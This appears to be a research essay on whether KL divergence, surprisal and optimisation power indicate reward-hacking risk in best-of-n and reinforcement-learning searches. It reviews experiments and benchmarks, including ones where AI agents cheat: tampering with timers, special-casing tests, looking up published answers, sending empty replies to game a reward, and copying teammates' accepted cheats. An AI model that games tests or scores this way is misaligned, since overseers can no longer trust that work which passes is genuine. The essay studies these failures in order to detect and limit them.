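| 8 | 1.20 | 2.72 | about 200 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 5.43 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 7.49 | about 200 |

A single draw with no search averages 1 nat, so a small value is not evidence of selection. Optimisation power also varies a good deal between runs, and with 128 draws, 90% of returned plans fall between 3.8 and 7.8 nats.

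The KL divergence is at most the average optimisation power for any search that never multiplies the model's probability of a plan by more than it does for a higher-scoring plan, and that treats equal scores alike. If such a search makes plan x r times as probable as the model does, it makes every plan that scores at least as well at least r times as probable. The model gives those plans a total probability of T(x), so the search gives them at least r T(x). A probability can't exceed 1, so r is at most 1/T(x), and averaging the logarithms over the search's plans gives the bound. The bound can fail for a program that ignores the score. For example, a program that always returns the same mediocre plan can have a KL divergence of 200 nats and an optimisation power of less than 1.

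Fixing the seed does not change the optimisation power of a plan. A plain sampler with its seed set to 42 returns a plan with a KL divergence of about 200 nats and, most likely, an optimisation power of about 1 nat. If someone tries 1,000 seeds, publishes the best one and calls the program a plain sampler, the plan's optimisation power will probably reveal the selection, since it averages about 7.5 nats.

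### Objections to optimisation power

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but the measure reflects this only after someone has assigned a probability to getting one in each place. This is easier for people who search a model's outputs, because they can sample from the base distribution, but the result still depends on which model they choose. If a company trains a model on a set of tests until it passes nearly every time, the optimisation power of a pass drops to almost zero, even though the training involved plenty of selection. Yudkowsky notes that people similarly give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find it.

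Another commenter objected that knowing more about an optimiser makes its results less surprising, so someone who knew everything would never see optimisation. The reply was that the measure is how surprising the result would be without an optimiser. In a search, this means using the model's probabilities from before any selection, however well the observer understands the search program.

The measure also doesn't depend on how a result came about. One commenter imagined two buttons side by side, one that creates the best possible world and one that dispenses a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but their scores are very different. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post, compares subtracting two numbers with solving hard logic puzzles. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at each, and a pocket calculator then scores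 as high as a program that can solve the puzzles.

That is a serious problem for a measure of intelligence. It matters less for judging one plan, where the route is relevant only if it affects which high-scoring plans the search tends to find. Best-of-n doesn't favour any plan over another with the same score, but an evolutionary search might, because changing earlier candidates may produce some kinds of plan far more easily than others.

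*How to measure optimisation power* raises a different objection, that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. It argues that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is 10,000 bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Commenters replied that how much a harder search improves the solution depends on the problem. If values run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99, another 100 bits of optimisation can't add more than 0.01.

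*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to account for how much better an outcome is by using utilities, which are numerical values for outcomes. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a sound measure shouldn't depend on either. One attempt calculated the share of expected utility that comes from outcomes at least this good, with utility measured from the worst outcome. Adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with a probability of zero could then make the optimisation power arbitrarily low. An approach by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, converts utilities into probabilities so that gains in utility become savings in bits, but doubling the scale of the utilities doubles the bits. The post leaves the problem unsolved. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the size of the differences in utility doesn't affect which plan it returns, though it does affect how much harm a bad plan can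 do.

### The share of exploits in the tail

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a more basic objection to his claim that the measure can be used directly in Bayesian updating, since a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence of an optimiser. The commenter saw the same fallacy here as with p-values, which give the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing unusual is going on. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome with only 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The outcome's low probability under chance means little until it is compared with its probability under an optimiser.

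The same goes for exploits. A tail probability of one in a million shows that the score is rare, but the risk depends on which outputs get such scores. For a threshold s, the relevant quantity is the share of exploits among base outputs that score s or better:

exploit share = p(exploits scoring at least s) / p(all outputs scoring at least s)

A search that draws from the model until something reaches s, and then stops, returns an exploit with exactly this probability.

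Suppose a model writes sorting programs and a search scores them by speed. One program in 10,000 is an exploit that tampers with the timer and can make it report any speed. The rest are legitimate, and faster legitimate programs are rarer.

| Honest programs reaching the threshold | Tail probability | Optimisation power (nats) | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10.01% | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11% | 6.8 | 9% |
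| 1 in a million | 0.0101% | 9.2 | 99% |

The exploits are no more common at the bottom of the table than at the top, but their share rises because honest programs stop reaching the threshold. Raising the threshold further has almost no effect on the optimisation power, which can't exceed 9.21 nats while one program in 10,000 reaches every threshold. When the fraction of programs reaching the threshold stops falling as the threshold rises, the cause is worth investigating, although it may not be an exploit.

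Suppose the search only tests whether the programs sort correctly, and the score is pass or fail. One program in 100 passes by sorting correctly, and one in 10,000 passes by special-casing the tests. The exploit share among passing programs is 0.0001/0.0101, or about 1%. If the search returns the first passing program it draws, best-of-100 returns an exploit 0.6% of the time and best-of-10,000 does so 1% of the time. Drawing more programs does not raise the risk above about 1%. In the earlier example, exploits were just as rare, but every exploit outscored every honest plan, so best-of-10,000 returned an exploit 63% of the time.

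Real specifications can resemble either task. The compiler task in *SpecBench* was more like the timing task, because the lookup table outscored the genuine compiler. Capping the score at a level that many legitimate plans can reach would make a task more like the pass/fail one, but the score would no longer distinguish a good plan from an excellent one.

In both tasks, every exploit reaches the threshold, so the exploit share is p(E)/T(x). If some fall short, the share is smaller. The optimisation power of a plan therefore gives an upper limit:

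exploit share ≤ p(E) / T(x)

This limit is far more useful for long plans than the certificate based on surprisal. If exploits make up 1 in 10,000 draws and one draw in ten scores as well as the returned plan, then at most 0.1% of the outputs that score that well are exploits, even if the plan has a surprisal of 200 nats. But the limit applies to the group of outputs, not to the plan itself, because a deterministic search could always pick the one exploit in the group.

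The limit can also be far too pessimistic. If no exploit can reach the threshold, the share is zero at any optimisation power. This is the case when a search looks for a proof and a sound proof checker scores each candidate.

Low optimisation power doesn't guarantee safety if exploits are common. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 frontier models on 23 hacking tasks and audited each run. With ordinary prompts, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. If we treat the models and tasks as one pool, a pass has an optimisation power of only 0.9 nats.

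Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis also tested prompts that told the models not to cheat. The harshest prompt cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but for four models an anti-cheating prompt increased cheating. The exploit share therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### When people ask for something rarer

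Some AI safety researchers use similar reasoning to argue that when a request to a model takes more bits, less probable failures start to matter. They consider using a language model to predict future AI safety research in a world where no AI has taken over. If the model assigns such a world a probability of 1 in 32, the request takes 5 bits. If the probability is nearer one in a million, the request takes about 20 bits, and events with similar odds become plausible explanations for why no AI has taken over. For example, an asteroid or a nuclear war might have stopped AI development, and neither is likely to leave researchers working productively.

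One reply distinguishes an unlikely request from a demanding one. Asking for a world with a specified pattern of rain and sunshine over 20 days might also take 20 bits, but each day's weather is ordinary, and the model doesn't have to imagine anything strange. Bayes' rule shows the difference. If A is the condition that people impose, then

share of failures after imposing A = p(failure) × P(A given failure) / P(A)

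If failures are just as likely as anything else to occur in that weather, the two probabilities of A cancel and the share doesn't change. For exploits, A is "scores at least s". The probabilities don't cancel in this case, because an exploit is by definition good at scoring.

A condition that looks innocent may not be. The same reply imagines choosing weather that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who favour strict regulation of AI win. Given that weather, a model might predict a world in which a powerful AI controls it. Similarly, ten coins have a 1-in-1,024 chance of all landing heads, but a person who finds ten heads laid out on a table will assume that somebody arranged them. So the number of bits limits how much the share of failures can grow, but the actual growth depends on how well the failures fit the request.

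### Imitating careful people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that exploits may not be rare enough even in a model that learned from careful people. Suppose the people never cheat, and a model that imitates them cheats once in 10,000 times but otherwise matches them perfectly. The KL divergence is 0.0001 nats with the people's distribution first, which is an excellent imitation by the standard used in language-model training. It is infinite with the model's distribution first, because the model does something the people never do. A search that returns only cheats, in the proportions in which the model writes them, is 9.2 nats from the model and infinitely far from the people.

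An imitator can't avoid this by being a better reasoner. In unfamiliar situations it doesn't know what the people would do, so it has to leave some probability for actions they would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The main steps are:

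1. Take any hypothesis that fits the people's behaviour so far. Build a second one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to pursuing maximum reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. It has to include a description of the event and the reward, a number used in the search for a good policy, and a little code.
3. The imitator therefore gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original, and no data from before the event can tell the two apart.
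4. A reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then act on the second hypothesis, at a KL cost of about Δ bits in total, however long it goes on.

The required KL divergence is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data raises it only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is extremely slow. An exploit with a short description may therefore have a low surprisal under the base distribution even if nobody in the training data did anything like it.

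They also ran a reinforcement learning experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was a separate program's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The agent also started from Mixtral, and its design limited its KL divergence from that model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

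With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the scoring program rated as neutral and worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget near the start to establish this pattern, and after that, staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

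A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event with a 1 in 22,026 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations the model learned from had a teacher who repeatedly responded to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but diverged by more than that from the people the model imitates. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a smaller divergence per token but at least as large a fraction of empty replies, so a low divergence per token is not reassuring.

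The theorem is about an imitator that nobody could build, and Mixtral is a poor approximation of it. The silence was simple, but not because it was optimal, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the policies with the highest rewards are simple. It does show that a simple, unhelpful pattern can add little KL divergence from a real model. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the people gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. If the true description of the people is among those hypotheses, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the people. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator yet.

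### How often agents cheat

The examples with one exploit in 10,000 are optimistic for many current AI agents. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

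Other tests give a similar spread. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the rates for 13 frontier models ranged from zero to 13.9%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the evaluation organisation METR as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. Such counts may be too low. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its own results as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases of cheating.

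At 4.1% per run, the chance that 100 independent runs include at least one cheat is

1 − 0.959¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Even at 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one occurrence in 100 runs is 55%. The per-run rates are uncertain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which puts the chance for 100 runs between 70% and nearly 100%. At 4.1%, the density-ratio limit on best-of-n risk, n times p(E), passes 100% at 25 draws, so it is uninformative from that point on.

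The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of a cheat. An average over scenarios doesn't establish either assumption. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 4%, but 100 runs of a randomly chosen scenario would include a cheat only 4% of the time.

Runs that share information can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem where no agent could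 see any teammate's work. There, 70% of agents previously exposed to an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty.

Best-of-n can keep its runs isolated, so cheats need not spread between them. Tree search and evolutionary search build on earlier candidates. If agents can see a successful cheat while they work on the next version, the cheating rate may rise during the search. A rate measured in isolated runs could then be much too low an estimate for the whole search.

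A cheat among 100 runs is harmless if the search doesn't return it. Whether the search returns it depends on the checker, the program that scores the runs. Suppose half of the runs pass honestly and 4.1% pass by cheating. A search that returns a random passing run will return a cheat about 7.6% of the time. The figure rises to 98% if the checker scores every cheat above every honest run, and falls to zero if the checker catches every cheat.

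## What experiments show

If surprisal tracked the risk of exploits, a search that avoided surprising outputs should produce more of what people actually want. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, ran the most direct test of this. They wanted to add a KL penalty to best-of-n, as researchers often do when training language models. To get a penalty for each candidate y, they treated y as the output of a search that always returns y. The KL divergence of such a search is the surprisal of y, so the modified search returns the candidate with the highest value of

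score(y) − β × surprisal(y)

Setting the penalty weight β to zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β selects the most probable candidate. The penalty for one reply can be hundreds of nats, but the KL divergence of best-of-128 itself is at most 3.86 nats.

The open language model Mistral 7B wrote 128 replies to each instruction. The search used scores from one reward model, the proxy, and a more accurate "gold" reward model was used in place of human judgement. On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, the rank correlation between proxy and gold scores was only 0.32 to 0.40, so there were plenty of errors for a good penalty to correct. The surprisal penalty improved results only marginally overall, and not at all in most cases.

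### Why the surprisal penalty did so little

Jinnai and colleagues also checked whether improbable replies were unusual in meaning. They used a separate network to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured each one's distance from the centre of the 128. The correlation between this distance and the reply's log-probability was between 0.04 and 0.10, so surprisal gave almost no information about which replies were outliers. A reply's average similarity to the rest of the pool was a much better indicator, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.85.

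That comparison favours similarity, because Jinnai and colleagues calculated both the similarity and the distance from the same embeddings. The near-zero result for log-probability doesn't have this problem. One reason for that result is that a model assigns separate probabilities to two wordings of the same answer, and these can differ a lot even if only a contraction has changed.

Some of the reported surprisals look wrong. Those for 128 replies to a question about Broadway actors range from 627 to 5,870, with a mean of 1,854. Each reply had at most 256 tokens, so the mean implies at least 7.2 nats per token, or a typical token probability of at most about 1 in 1,400.

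The highest value is impossible under the stated settings. The sampler kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so the last token it kept was the most probable of those sharing the remaining 10%. Mistral has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so that token had a probability above 1 in 320,000 and a surprisal below 12.7 nats. A 256-token reply therefore could not exceed about 3,250 nats. The figures may include padding or other text besides the reply. If the penalty was calculated the same way, the experiment was a poorer test of surprisal than it seems.

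Average similarity worked better than surprisal. A search that gave each candidate a bonus for its average similarity to the others beat ordinary best-of-n in most settings. The bonus helped most when the proxy was poor, and it had little or no effect when the proxy and gold models were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

### Fifteen comparisons

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports fuller results from 15 settings, which combine five proxy reward models with three sets of prompts. The researchers tuned each method's weight on one set of prompts, then measured how often the gold model scored the method's reply above the one from ordinary best-of-128. A tie counted as half a win, so a method identical to best-of-n would score 50%.

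| Method | Lowest win rate | Highest win rate | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random reply | 0.8% | 52.7% | 23.8% |
| Surprisal penalty | 13.9% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Randomised KL penalty | 1.4% | 42.3% | 19.3% |
| Embedding-distance penalty | 49.0% | 62.2% | 51.8% |
| Preference for longer replies | 49.9% | 54.8% | 51.3% |

The surprisal penalty never beat ordinary best-of-n. Its tuned weight was 0.0001, the smallest value available, in all 15 settings. A weight of zero would have matched ordinary best-of-n, scoring exactly 50%, so a finer grid would probably have selected a weight close to zero. The penalty did worst with SHP-Large and SHP-XL, two proxies that give scores between 0 and 1. Even at the smallest weight, an extra 300 nats of surprisal lowers a reply's score by 0.03 points, which can be more than the difference between two good replies.

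The penalty acted mostly as a preference for short replies. The correlation between a reply's length and its probability was between −0.85 and −0.92, since each extra token adds surprisal. The correlation between probability and gold reward was between −0.22 and 0.09. A term that instead penalised short replies, by subtracting β divided by the length, did slightly better than best-of-n. With β at 20, a 20-token reply lost 1 point and a 200-token reply lost 0.1. The gold model may itself give long replies higher scores, though the correlation between its scores and length was only about 0.1 across all replies.

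Most of the gains in the table are small. With 805 to 1,000 prompts per setting, chance alone gives each win rate a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The two large gains for the embedding-distance penalty, 62.2% and 57.1%, came on prompts about harmlessness, where the proxies' rank correlations with the gold model were only 0.09 and 0.14. In the first of these settings, a random reply beat the best-of-128 reply 52.7% of the time, so the search did no better than picking a reply at random. A useful measure of risk should have helped there, but the surprisal penalty's win rate was only 46.9%.

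### The randomised KL penalty

Ichihara and colleagues also tried a KL penalty on a whole distribution over the 128 candidates instead of on one candidate at a time. The search then picks a reply at random, with probability proportional to

p(y) × exp[score(y) / β]

The theoretical case for this rule is that it gives the best average score against an adversary who can secretly lower the true reward of some replies, within a budget. The budget requires that exp(reduction/β), averaged over the model's probabilities, is at most 1. Every term in that average is positive, so the adversary can lower the reward of any single reply by at most β times its surprisal. The surprisal penalty therefore subtracts the largest error the budget allows for each reply. An ordinary reply with a surprisal of 200 nats loses 200β even if nothing is wrong with it.

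The randomised version did worse than a random reply in 10 of the 15 settings. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the proxies' real errors were larger than the budget allows, or that the model's probabilities had too little to do with quality. But an error in the program or in the tuning seems likely. At a weight of 0.0001, a lead of 0.001 in penalised score makes one reply 22,000 times as likely as another, so the randomised version should return almost the same replies as the surprisal penalty and win about as often. Tuning instead chose the largest available weight, 20, in 11 settings.

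The method also counts the model's probabilities twice, once when the model generates the candidates and again when the search weights them by p(y). As the penalty's weight grows, the search therefore favours the most probable of the 128 candidates, usually a short one, whereas a true KL penalty would bring it closer to plain sampling. This makes the low win rates weak evidence against KL divergence as a measure of how extreme a search is.

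With any of these penalties, the density ratio is still at most 128, because each method in the table returns one of the same 128 draws.

### How true reward varies with KL divergence

The classic experiment is from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model in place of human raters, trained proxies on its judgements, and optimised language models against the proxies. They used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and followed the gold score as the KL divergence grew. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the change in gold score followed these curves:

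best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The best-of-n and reinforcement learning curves both rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence because KL divergence grows with the square of d. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at e times the d of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

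The two methods could have quite different gold scores at the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than the other method to raise the gold score, and also more to lower it. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods, which suggests that the proxy score was a better guide than KL divergence for comparing them. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the gold score.

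The reinforcement-learning curve also describes methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve fitted win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

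The fitted curves describe where a peak was, and the constants change with the reward model. In one example from Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy score v is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to v¹²(1 − v), with a maximum of 1. High scores are good up to about 0.92 and then quickly become bad. The average true reward has a simple formula, and changing the exponent from 12 to 120 shows how little the KL divergence determines:

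| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | True reward, exponent 12 | True reward, exponent 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 120 | 3.80 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Increasing the number of draws from 12 to 120 reduces the true reward by two-thirds in one case and triples it in the other, even though the searches have the same KL divergence and the same proxy scores.

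Khalaf and colleagues found similar variety with trained reward models. They used 800 prompts, each with 12,600 replies from a small language model, and trained proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a gold model. In half of the datasets, they reversed a random 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between human raters. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. With others it fell from the start, and with a few it fell or stayed flat before rising late. The problems were worse with proxies trained on less data or noisier labels. They plotted the true reward against the number of draws, but with so many distinct replies, the same number of draws means nearly the same KL divergence for every proxy.

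Their method finds the peak from a sample of replies with both proxy and gold scores, by locating the n at which one more draw stops raising the average gold score. It doesn't require the language model's probabilities, so someone who can get a sample of trustworthy scores can find the right amount of search without using KL divergence or surprisal.

### Penalties that depend on the proxy's quality

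Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, bring the quality of the proxy into the limit. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base distribution, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. They proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × {proxy gain − √[(1 − r²) χ²]}

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, here the coverage coefficient minus 1. With a perfect proxy the second term vanishes and the search can go as far as it likes. A weaker proxy makes the same departure from the model more dangerous.

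For best-of-n, χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores follow a bell curve, the theorem guarantees an improvement for up to three draws when r is 0.4 and up to seven when r is 0.6. Extending the guarantee to best-of-128 would require an r of about 0.95. Real searches can do much better than this worst case. One of the proxies that Ichihara and colleagues tested had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the gold model on AlpacaFarm, and best-of-128 with that proxy still beat a random reply in about 80% of comparisons.

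The theorem also suggests how strong a penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the method with a weight equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), which is 0.92 standard deviations when r is 0.4 and 0.44 when r is 0.9. Here too, estimating r requires the true reward for some outputs, and a correlation measured on ordinary outputs may miss an exploit that almost never appears in them. The chi-squared term allows for this by growing quickly when the search favours rare outputs.

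For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to how often a policy reaches each combination of situation and action. In a driving simulation, a car that exploited its reward stopped indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers rarely do. A penalty on visits to that situation lasts as long as the car stays there. In their experiments, which included training a language model on human feedback, chi-squared penalties of this kind generally prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

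### Searching through an image model's noise

In image generators, a search can optimise the random numbers themselves. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it until an image remains. The noise completely determines the image, so choosing the noise amounts to choosing the seed. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, start from one random noise vector and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises the image's score.

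Best-of-n can only return something the model drew, but this search has no such limit. Tang and colleagues found that it sometimes reached high-scoring images that the model would not ordinarily produce. To counter this, they use results from high-dimensional statistics to penalise noise that would be very improbable as a random draw.

Penalising the surprisal of the noise would pull the search towards a vector of all zeros, which, like the run of 1,000 heads, has the lowest surprisal but does not resemble an ordinary draw. Keeping the surprisal near its average would still allow patterned noise, like the 900–100 sequence.

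Noise that looks typical can still produce an unusual image. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) showed in *MIRA* that tiny changes to the noise can produce very different images. They tested Tang and colleagues' method, with its penalty in place, on a score that rewarded only darkness. The method returned almost completely black images and left out things the prompt had asked for, such as a white cat.

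Zhai and colleagues instead penalise an estimate of the KL divergence between the images produced from the adjusted noise and those produced from the original noise. Their method gave lower scores but better images, and people preferred its results in 80.3% of direct comparisons with rival methods. The baseline is the image model with its original noise, not the model's distribution over all images. In the experiments, the search adjusted the noise at every step, so each set of noise gave exactly one image, and the true KL divergence between two different images would be infinite. The penalty is a finite approximation based on the model's denoising calculations. Its success supports measuring changes in the image rather than in the noise, but does not cleanly test KL divergence.

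### Penalising only the suspicious outputs

A KL penalty discourages useful departures from the reference model along with harmful ones. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried to separate the two while training an image model by reinforcement learning. They compared each image's rank under the training score with its average rank under two other reward models, and applied the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose training score looked most inflated. They also replaced the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training, and gave extra credit to good images that differed from the rest.

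One training score measured whether images matched complicated prompts, for example by showing the right number of objects. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in the training, gives a check on image quality:

| Training method | Training score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
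| Selective penalty, no diversity credit | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full method | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The selective penalty kept the whole gain in training score and prevented most of the damage to quality, but penalising every image gave the best HPSv3 result. He and colleagues also changed the reference model, so it is unclear how much the selection itself contributed.

In another test, a strong KL penalty on every image held back a change that people wanted. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, the model had to draw ten. The original model managed this 1% of the time, so drawing ten objects correctly was a large departure from it. Training raised the figure to 9% with the strong penalty, 28% with no penalty and 38% with the full method.

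### From reward models to agents' plans

In most of the language experiments above, one reward model stands in for the specification and another for what people want, but neither is an exact substitute. When Jinnai and colleagues compared the gold model's judgements with those of GPT-4o, the average agreement was between 0.71 and 0.75. A reward model's errors are also often a matter of degree, such as scoring a long reply slightly too high. By contrast, a table of memorised test answers is useless however well it scores, and an average gold reward can hide a few such failures.

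None of these language studies measured how often an agent's plan was an exploit and compared that rate with both surprisal and KL divergence. An experiment could do this by running an open model, whose token probabilities anyone can calculate, on programming tasks with visible and hidden tests. Researchers would collect a large pool of independent attempts at each task, then simulate best-of-n for many values of n by drawing from the pool. The number of draws would give an upper limit on the KL divergence. The surprisal should count only the tokens the model wrote, because an agent's record also contains program output and error messages.

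If the tests contradict the written task, any plan that passes them is certainly an exploit, but there are no honest passes to compare it with. Hidden tests would make it possible to compare the surprisals of honest and dishonest plans of similar length, but would mislabel some plans. If exploits are rare, the experiment would need many searches. Reliably distinguishing an exploit rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 independent searches at each setting.
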